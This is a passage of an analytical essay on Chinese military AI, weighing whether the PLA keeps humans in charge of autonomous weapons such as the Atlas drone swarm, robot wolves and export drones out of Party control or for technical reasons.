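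The AI commander replaced human commanders in simulated wars because too few senior commanders had time to take part, according to casawi.eu's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a copy of Chen's story. The PLA wanted to test its plans for places such as Taiwan and the South China Sea in many simulations, and large ones need senior commanders to respond to surprises. The researchers also designed the machine to imitate human commanders, including their personalities and flaws. That makes sense for a realistic war game, but it would be an odd way to replace generals whom Xi considered incompetent or disloyal.

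Chen gives a political reason for the confinement, writing that China forbids AI to lead its forces because the Party commands the military and only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. This is one of the few direct statements of the control thesis about a particular system, though Chen does not attribute it to Jia's team. Chen also writes that drones and robot dogs at the front are gaining "the power to fire" while people keep command at headquarters. If so, the control thesis would not hold at the front, only at headquarters, but Chen names no weapon or rule that would confirm this claim about the front.

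In March 2025 a report on an exercise seemed to describe an AI command system in use at the front. According to Singer and Graham (2025), in *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle*, a system made by the Chinese arms company Norinco sent out drones, tracked targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. These are nearly all the steps of an attack, but it is unclear from this account whether anyone had to approve the plan before the first strike or the follow-up strikes. Norinco had shown the system at the 2024 Zhuhai air show (Defense One, 2025), and a company with a product to sell has reason to stress what the machine does and play down the officer's role.

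The battalion agent came from a different institution and has a more limited role, so it does not show that the virtual commander has been used outside the laboratory.

### Staged successes and fabricated results

State media choose which exercises to show, and they mostly show ones that went well. When they admit failures, they usually present them as past problems that the unit has since fixed. Besides the jets that broke through, the 71st Group Army brigade told reporters about a radar sergeant who drew a large zero in his notebook after a Rocket Force unit's jamming filled his screen with static. The 75th Group Army described infantry who hid from a drone under trees, but its thermal camera found them and artillery "killed" them. The newspaper dates each of these failures only to "that year" and reports that the unit has since reformed and now succeeds. Such stories give analysts some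 evidence of the PLA's past problems, but much less of its present ones.

Published accounts of Chinese war games may be meant to send a message, even when they report a Chinese defeat. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post described a war game in which American missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. RUSI's *The Humble Brag* points out that the account also hinted at advanced Chinese electronic warfare, and questions what Beijing wanted readers to conclude.

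In May 2026 the PLA Daily warned that some units had little trust in their new systems, and that others treated new equipment as "treasured assets" and locked it away, according to The Star. Footage of a robot dog may therefore show a machine that its unit rarely uses. The lack of trust is also another possible explanation for human control, since a crew that distrusts its software will check every target, whatever the Party wants.

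The leadership evidently thinks that some units go further and lie. Lim reports that the Central Military Commission's disciplinary rules against fabricated training results, issued at the end of 2025, also warn against "false war-preparedness". Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, proficiency reports and maintenance books among the effects of corruption that could weaken the PLA in a war.

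False results could end up in the PLA's software because, as Nouwens explains, simulated training is also meant to produce data for a future "command brain". Suppose, hypothetically, that a direct assault on a beach succeeds in 50% of exercises and a slower landing in 65%. A senior general is known to favour the direct assault, so units report that it succeeds 80% of the time, but they report the slower landing's results accurately. Software trained on these reports will recommend the direct assault. If units had exaggerated both results equally, the software would have overestimated both plans' chances of success but still recommended the better one. Fear of a particular superior is likely to produce the uneven exaggeration that does more damage.

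The data can be bad even if nobody lies. The 71st Group Army brigade used to let soldiers rehearse several times before a test, until their hands were "warm", so its records would have shown how well they did on a later attempt rather than on the first, which is the only one they would get against an enemy. The sergeant with the zero in his notebook had memorised every kind of jamming that his brigade's practice targets could produce. An algorithm trained on the same targets might well have failed in the same way.

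The PLA is trying to assess training with measurements instead of impressions. The Rocket Force brigade's AI now identifies which team reacted slowly, whereas instructors used to score partly by feel. An air force unit has built software that writes a review of each flight from recorded data, and several other aviation units are trying it out, according to PLA Daily. Recorded reaction times are harder to fake than a written report. But a unit can still choose an easy opponent or practise the scenario in advance, so accurate data may still describe an unrealistic performance.

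False results could also distort the choice between officers and machines. If officers inflate their scores, the leadership will see less need to replace them, and if engineers inflate trial results, it will trust the machines too much. If the leadership believed the engineers but suspected the officers, it might let machines make decisions that officers would have made better.

### What the trials favour

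On balance, the published trials are slight evidence against substitution, mainly because the air-defence brigade responded to a problem of speed by letting a company commander decide. That choice is perhaps one and a half times as likely under the control thesis as under substitution, which would move an analyst from even odds to 60% for control. This estimate assumes a version of the control thesis that allows officers more freedom, such as the one based on punishment. Li's new authority would also be surprising under Kania's version, in which the PLA distrusts initiative in people as well as machines.

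The battalion agent is weak evidence for the opposite thesis. It is consistent with doubts about officers' skill, but an army that trusted its majors would also want them to decide faster. In the reports that identify who ordered an attack, a person did, but state media would want to show that whichever thesis is true.

One candid report could outweigh all of this evidence if it recorded disagreements between operators and software. Suppose a brigade disclosed that its software proposed 80 targets during an exercise, that operators rejected 12, and that nine of those rejections were correct. Human approval would have prevented nine mistaken attacks. If the brigade then removed the approval step even when it had the time and a working link to get approval, doubts about the operators' skill could not justify the change, and distrust of their loyalty would become a serious explanation. Suppose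 instead that 11 of the 12 rejections were wrong and the software made almost no mistakes. A brigade that still required approval would be giving up accuracy to keep a person in charge, and immature technology could not explain that choice.

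## Weapons in service and weapons sold abroad

A crew can delegate to a weapon only the tasks it is technically able to perform. For example, a drone must be able to recognise warships before it can select one as a target. Chinese television, arms makers and trade shows have revealed a fair amount about what the newest weapons can do by themselves, but very little about what soldiers are permitted to let them do.

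### Eight weapons

In this table, "shown" means that the PLA or a manufacturer has displayed the weapon, without public evidence that a unit uses it.

| Weapon | Status | Steps it performs by itself | Who approves fire | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1130 close-in gun on warships | In service | Track to engage, in automatic mode | The crew, by switching that mode on | Inferred from how such guns work in other navies |
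| J-6 fighters converted into one-way attack drones | Converted, according to press reports | Flight to the target | Probably planners, before take-off | A think tank citing Reuters |
| GJ-11 stealth drone | In air force use | Not published | Apparently its operators | State television |
| GJ-12 drone wingman | Shown | Not published | Probably a crew member in a nearby fighter | State newspapers |
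| Atlas drone swarm | Tested | Find, fix, track and engage, possibly target | Unclear | State television and an engineer |
| Norinco robot wolves | Shown | Scouting and some coordination | Not published | The manufacturer's spokesman |
| Light loitering munitions launched from an uncrewed vehicle | Shown, for export | Find to engage, as advertised | Not published | A state news agency repeating a product description |
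| Ziyan armed helicopter drones | Marketed abroad | Targeted strikes, as advertised | Not confirmed | Advertising and an American official's remark |

The Type 1130 is the clearest case of a PLA weapon that can attack by itself. It fires 30 mm shells at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences, when there is too little time for anyone to approve each burst. North University of China brought a related land-based weapon to the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026. China Youth Daily reported that it can destroy small attack drones from 100 metres away. Both weapons fire at machines, so they are weak evidence of whether the PLA would let a weapon attack people by itself.

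The converted J-6 is probably less autonomous than it looks. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that China has turned more than 200 of these obsolete jets into one-way attack drones with automatic flight control. Such an aircraft may have no pilot and no link to a human operator. But if planners load the coordinates of a runway before take-off, they have chosen the target, and the aircraft only has to reach it, as cruise missiles have done for decades.

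Ground robots are more worrying because many of their likely targets are people. Norinco's robot wolves come in scouting, strike and suicide versions. At Zhuhai, the company presented them in groups of three as squads for reconnaissance, support and clearing. Its spokesman, Ben Chi, told China Youth Daily that the wolves could connect to an intelligent command system, but the newspaper did not report who would approve their use of fire.

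The Institute for the Study of War also describes state media footage of ground vehicles with guns or grenade launchers, meant partly for suppressive fire in cities. Soldiers use suppressive fire against places where an enemy may be hiding. Deciding which windows to treat as hostile would be much harder for a machine than recognising a destroyer.

The same airshow featured a humanoid robot that can serve as "acting commander" of a group of unmanned machines, according to China Youth Daily. The robot is still a prototype, and it would lead robot wolves rather than soldiers. Its other jobs include crawling and placing explosive charges. The title does not establish how much authority a human officer would lose, although it sounds like a clear example of the substitution thesis. A lieutenant would keep all his authority if the robot only passed his orders to the wolves, but he would lose much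 of it if the robot decided which house they attack.

### The Atlas demonstration

Atlas is a drone swarm carried on trucks. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes its three kinds of vehicle: the Swarm-2, which launches the drones, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The Swarm-2 bears the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company. It holds 48 fixed-wing drones and launches one every three seconds, so it can launch them all in under two and a half minutes. The crew can choose the launch order, such as scouts first, then jammers, then attack drones. In the air, the drones share their positions to keep formation and avoid collisions.

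On 25 March 2026 CCTV, China's state broadcaster, showed what it called the first demonstration of the whole process. Engineers had set up three similar-looking targets on a test range, one of which represented a command vehicle. Atlas scouted the area, "autonomously identified" the command vehicle and launched its drones. One locked on to the target and hit it.

The English report is easy to misread because it involves two command vehicles. The swarm identified the enemy's command vehicle, which was the target. A person directs the swarm from Atlas's own command vehicle. CCTV's Chinese text calls both vehicles *zhikongche*.

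The software performed the fix step by picking one object out of three, but it is less clear whether it also made the lethal decision. An engineer, Zhang Wei, announced that the swarm had identified the vehicle and then said, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." An operator may have given the order at that point, in which case "autonomous" described only the flight and the homing. Or the engineers may have told Atlas in advance to find and destroy a command vehicle. A unit that used Atlas that way in war would be delegating the decision, because the software would judge which vehicle met the description. CCTV's footage also includes a screen showing the "designated target", but CCTV did not explain who had designated it.

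The test was also easy. A program that chose at random would have been right one time in three, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. All three objects were targets, so a mistake would have had no consequences. A harder test would have replaced one of them with an ambulance, or left out the command vehicle to see whether Atlas held its fire.

CCTV reported that a single operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two launch vehicles. EurAsian Times (2026), relaying the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributes that number to a single command vehicle. Both can be true, but a command vehicle might hold several people. If one person had to check 96 separate targets at 30 seconds each, this would take 48 minutes, and the drones might run out of fuel by then. Approving one target for many drones would be much faster. Many drones apparently shared one target on the range,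 though possibly nobody approved it.

The Chinese text compares the operator to someone holding nearly a hundred kites on one string, which suggests that the operator controls the swarm as a whole but has little control over any single drone. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British think tank RUSI, describes current swarm technology similarly, as one operator with many platforms, and distinguishes it from drones that react collectively to new situations.

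The Institute for the Study of War calls Atlas a PLA system, but the person who explained it on television worked for a research institute, and none of these accounts names a unit that has it. Interest in swarms also predates Xi's rule. The think tank cites a study that traced the first PLA-linked swarm patent application to 2009. On the day of the Atlas broadcast, the PLA Daily argued that AI would let drones overcome jamming and fight in swarms. Jamming and a long-standing research programme are enough to explain Atlas without assuming distrust of officers.

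### CETC's own assessment

In September 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an unusually frank account of the progress of Chinese drone swarms. Liang (2026) summarises the institute's judgement of five swarm abilities in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*.

| Ability | What CETC says China has achieved | What CETC says remains |
|---|---|---|
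| Survival | Swarms of similar drones recover from losses and lost communications | Mixed swarms of air, ground and sea vehicles under heavy jamming |
| Awareness | Drones combine their data to screen targets and see through camouflage | Small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning | Formation changes, routes and dynamic task allocation | New tactics and adaptation against an active opponent |
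| Execution | The full sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination between different vehicles and services |
| Learning | Improvement through accumulated experience and simulated opponents | Fully autonomous learning during operations |

CETC considers dynamic task allocation, in which software reassigns jobs among the drones as conditions change, "fully mastered". The term could cover software that chooses targets as well as software that only distributes drones among targets a person has approved. Suppose an operator approves attacks on four enemy ships and the software sends three drones to each. When gunfire destroys two of the drones heading for one ship, the software diverts a replacement from another ship. The operator has still made the lethal decision, because he or she approved the target. But if a fifth warship appears and the software assigns drones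 to it without approval, the machine has chosen a target.

Adaptive tactics are harder because the enemy adapts too. The fleet under attack might switch off its radars, release decoys or hide among merchant ships. CETC says that Chinese engineers are still exploring how a swarm should respond. That would give a commander a good technical reason to keep a person in the decision, so an outsider who saw him do so could not assume that the Party's demand for control was the reason.

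The claim about lost communications is more ambiguous. CETC describes networks in which drones pass messages to each other without a central node. A swarm that lost contact with the command vehicle might therefore restore its internal links and keep operating as a group without human supervision. It is unclear from Liang's summary whether such a swarm would finish an approved attack, look for new targets or go home.

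CETC's admissions of weakness in its own field are more believable than its claims of success. It even complained about duplicated projects and hype, and warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. But it also earns money from research contracts, and unsolved problems help justify new ones. The capabilities it wants to develop next include learning that continues in the field without human involvement, which comes close to "evolution", one of the five traits in China's definition of an unacceptable weapon.

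### Capability and permission

A weapon may have an automatic mode that its users are not allowed to switch on. The crew of a close-in gun could let it fire at any fast object approaching the ship, but a sensible captain would leave that mode off in a busy harbour with civilian helicopters overhead. Use of the mode depends on orders, so even complete knowledge of the gun's software would not reveal when PLA captains are allowed to use it.

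Missile designers have planned for the same choice. Kania quotes a senior designer at CASIC, a state missile manufacturer, who expected commanders to control future cruise missiles in real time or "to use a fire-and-forget mode". "Fire-and-forget" could mean that the missile attacks only the ship the commander picked, which leaves the lethal decision with him, or that it may pick a different ship when it arrives, which hands the decision to the missile.

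Engineers may need years to develop software that can recognise warships in bad weather, but the Central Military Commission could authorise its use in an afternoon. A leadership that wanted to keep human control in peacetime but be free to drop it in war would build the automatic mode and lock it. A leadership that had already decided to bypass its officers, but preferred to keep that quiet, would do the same, so a locked mode does not show which policy the leadership has chosen.

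Features that leave the decision to attack to a person also provide most of the capability a weapon needs to attack by itself. Software that draws a box around a warship on an operator's screen has already found and identified the ship. To make the weapon attack by itself, engineers mainly have to connect that output to the weapon's firing controls, though making it reliable enough to trust would take much longer. The PLA could therefore come close to having an autonomous weapon even if it only meant to help its operators.

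Evidence that the PLA had paid extra to make the automatic mode hard to use would be more informative. A software lock costs almost nothing, and a programmer can remove it before a battle. Circuitry that physically blocks the warhead until it receives an operator's code costs money, and it may fail when the enemy jams the signal. The control thesis, unlike substitution, gives the leadership a reason to accept the expense and the risk of failure on a weapon whose software had already proved reliable.

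### What is visible from outside

Outsiders can see antennas, operators' seats and, sometimes, how many people run a system. An uncrewed vehicle that carries small drones, shown in official videos before the Zhuhai airshow, has five antennas of different lengths. An observer told China News Service that they might be used to steer the vehicle, launch and land the drones, receive satellite signals and send back data. The antennas show that the designers expected communication with people, but the drones may still be able to attack without a message from a person.

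A fibre-optic cable is better evidence than a radio antenna that a drone's operator is meant to stay in control. Shi Yang, a columnist for the Chinese news site Guancha, notes that fibre-guided drones have become popular at the front in Ukraine because they are extremely hard to jam. The operator stays in contact with the drone until impact, which removes the strongest military reason for letting it choose its own target. The fibre limits the drone's range, so it could not be used against a destroyer hundreds of kilometres away. Still, large PLA orders for these drones would mean that the PLA was paying to keep people involved, at least at short range. We would learn little about the Party from such orders, since both sides in Ukraine have also adopted fibre-guided drones.

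Long-distance links also do not settle whether the Chinese military is willing to let machines make lethal decisions. A subsidiary of a state space company planned to use its Hongshan control system to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. According to *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026), Hongshan can link drones, ground vehicles and boats and use AI to generate strike plans. The company also advertises "traceability", which would appeal to a Party that wants to be able to establish responsibility afterwards.

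The military commentator Song Zhongping told Liang that the remote machines need to make decisions themselves to make up for satellite delays. Such delays are a good reason to let a drone steer itself, but a poor reason to let it approve an attack. Sending a command through a geostationary satellite and receiving the reply takes about half a second, which an operator who spends a minute checking a ship will not notice. A system like Hongshan would also make skip-echelon command easier, since a distant headquarters could direct an attack without going through the local commander.

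The number of people per machine is among the more useful public figures.

| System | People | Machines | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11, first live strike | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Autonomous platoon" shown at Zhuhai in 2026 | Between 11 and 19 | More than 100 | At least 5 to 9 |
| Atlas | 1 | Up to 96 | Up to 96 |

Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) credits two operators with a first-round hit in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike. They could give one target their full attention. China Youth Daily, the source of the platoon figures, wrote that about a dozen people control the machines from consoles in vehicles, with the help of augmented-vision glasses. Someone responsible for eight machines could look at each camera in turn, though perhaps not during a fight; nobody could do that with 96 machines.

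The equipment allows these ratios, but a unit may use more people or fewer machines. The GJ-11 story was also partly about the air force's first female drone operators, so the broadcaster had reason to emphasize the people.

The air force has given its drone wingmen a visible human supervisor. Newdick (2026) reports in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* that Beijing has publicised the GJ-11 working with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters. The newer GJ-12, which debuted at Zhuhai in December, can carry guided weapons for use against aircraft and ground targets. A Global Times column that week predicted that drones would have only limited autonomy in combat for a long time, and that the second crew member in two-seat versions of the fighters would therefore operate them.

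The column contrasted this with the American plan, under which the pilot of a single-seat fighter would direct two drones, or even as many as eight. An American general, Luke Cropsey, has acknowledged that pilots could not process that much information in real time. The United States hopes that AI will reduce the load, while China has put another officer in the aircraft. Giving that officer responsibility counts somewhat against the substitution thesis, but the column attributes the choice to the limits of the technology and does not specify whether the officer approves each shot or only assigns tasks.

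A better comparison between officers and machines may become possible. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) describes models of a light fighter that would come in crewed and uncrewed versions. A military commentator told Fan and Liang that nobody was known to have built both versions of a current fighter on one production line. If the PLA bought both versions, a pilot and a program would fly almost the same aircraft on the same missions, so any difference in what each may attack without permission would be hard to attribute to the aircraft.

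Those permissions would almost certainly be secret, like the PLA's other rules of engagement. Nouwens concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because they lack systematic and reliable information.

### Ziyan and the claim of 2019

Foreigners can sometimes learn more about the weapons China exports than about the PLA's own. The most prominent allegation about autonomous Chinese exports came in November 2019 from Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary. In remarks that Kania quotes, he said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones in the Middle East and advertising them as "capable of full autonomy", even for targeted strikes.

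Esper did not name a product, but Kania thinks he may have meant one from Ziyan, a Chinese company that makes armed helicopter drones and markets them as autonomous. Esper's statement was about advertising, and it was compatible both with drones that select their own targets and with drones that fly themselves to a place where an operator selects the target.

A month earlier, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations had called for a treaty on fully autonomous weapons "to prevent automated killing by machines". The kind of sale Esper described would embarrass those diplomats but might not breach the ban they proposed, which was too narrow to cover most such weapons.

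No public evidence since then seems to confirm that a buyer used a Ziyan drone to select and attack a target without human approval. Confirming this would be difficult even if the buyer cooperated, as the dispute over Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya showed. Investigators would need the drone's software, its settings at the time of the attack and probably the operator's log. Without them, Esper's remark remains evidence that companies thought buyers wanted autonomy.

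### Wing Loong and CH drones

China's best-selling armed drones are much more conventional, with crews on the ground controlling them. The Wing Loong, from the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC, and the CH series, from the state space company CASC, are large aircraft that carry missiles and watch an area for many hours. Iraq flew CH-4s against Islamic State, and United Nations investigators reported Wing Loongs supporting Khalifa Haftar's forces in Libya.

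Price and politics explain much of the success of Chinese drones abroad. Kania notes that they cost less than American drones and that Chinese companies have sold to militaries that American companies could not or would not supply. Shi also credits American export restrictions with opening the market. According to Kania, CASC has also set up CH-4 factories in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. Customers bought these aircraft because they could get them, not necessarily because they preferred machines to officers.

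The PLA Air Force flies its own versions of the Wing Loong, the GJ-1 and GJ-2, so China sells something close to what it uses. This is weak evidence about its willingness to let machines make lethal decisions, since remote crews normally operate such drones in every country. CH-4 and Wing Loong sales would be more revealing if only buyers or only PLA crews had an automatic attack mode.

### What sellers offered at Zhuhai in 2026

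The Zhuhai airshow opened on 7 December 2026 with more than 1,100 exhibitors, and its organisers had expanded it to include AI and autonomous weapons. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) calls it the only regular event where the public can closely observe Chinese military hardware, "particularly export models". Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *China touts new era of military capability at air show* (2026) considered the show more important for strategic signalling than for sales. Delegations from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other countries attended, as did a few American air force officers.

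CASC displayed the CH-9, a large drone that now comes in three versions. Deng (2026), in *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, lists their tasks as maritime patrol, air-to-air defence and strikes on ground targets from a distance. Two cheaper models, the CH-1B and CH-1C, are meant for mass production, one for long flights and the other for speed. Air combat leaves the operator less time, and large numbers mean more aircraft to watch, so both create pressure for more autonomy. But Deng does not describe how any of these drones would select a target.

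The plainest description of delegation comes from a China News Service report on a tracked, uncrewed vehicle. It carries dozens of light loitering munitions, which can circle within a range of more than ten kilometres and then "autonomously search for and attack enemy targets". Taken literally, this would meet the definition of delegation unless a person approved the target between the search and the attack. The vehicle also has a 12.7 mm machine gun for self-defence, which can do far less damage than the munitions, but the agency describes it as remote-controlled, so a person would operate it.

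The description may be accurate, since software that recognises a tank is no longer unusual. But exhibitors at Zhuhai choose their wording to suit fashion and the organisers' rules. Shi recalls that after 2022 so many companies brought loitering munitions that the organisers restricted the word "suicide". Exhibitors responded by relabelling the same weapons as "target drones" that could carry a payload. A seller could just as easily add the word "autonomously", or remove it if it became awkward for Chinese diplomats.

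### Do exports reveal what the PLA prefers?

Exports are poor evidence of the PLA's preferences, both because sellers exaggerate and because buyers' requirements shape the product. A small Gulf state with few trained operators might pay extra for drones that need little supervision, while a government that depends on Western allies might insist on human approval to avoid a scandal.

China might also export autonomous weapons that it would not use itself. If the Party keeps people in charge because it fears losing control of its own forces, it has much less to fear from an autonomous drone in a foreign army. A foreign army's mistake could damage China's reputation, but it would not weaken the Party's hold on the PLA. The control thesis therefore gives no strong reason to expect restraint in exports. The substitution thesis does not predict much about exports either, since Xi's distrust of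 Chinese officers gives him no reason to sell these weapons abroad.

China might keep its most autonomous weapons for itself to stop rivals from studying them. Buyers lose drones in battle, and the other side can recover the wreckage. The PLA could therefore have a much more capable version of a modest export model.

Some designs serve both markets. Kania describes JARI, an uncrewed warship revealed in 2018 that a Chinese shipbuilder reportedly designed for both the PLA Navy and export. If a buyer were to publish the manual and it contained a mode for attacking ships without approval, analysts could be fairly confident that the manufacturer knew how to build that mode. They would need the Chinese navy's manual to learn whether the PLA wanted it. If the navy had the mode removed even though it worked reliably abroad, immature technology could not explain the choice, and the removal would be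 evidence for the control thesis. If the navy kept the mode, analysts would still have to find out whether a captain may switch it on, and what he may attack on his own authority when his radio fails.
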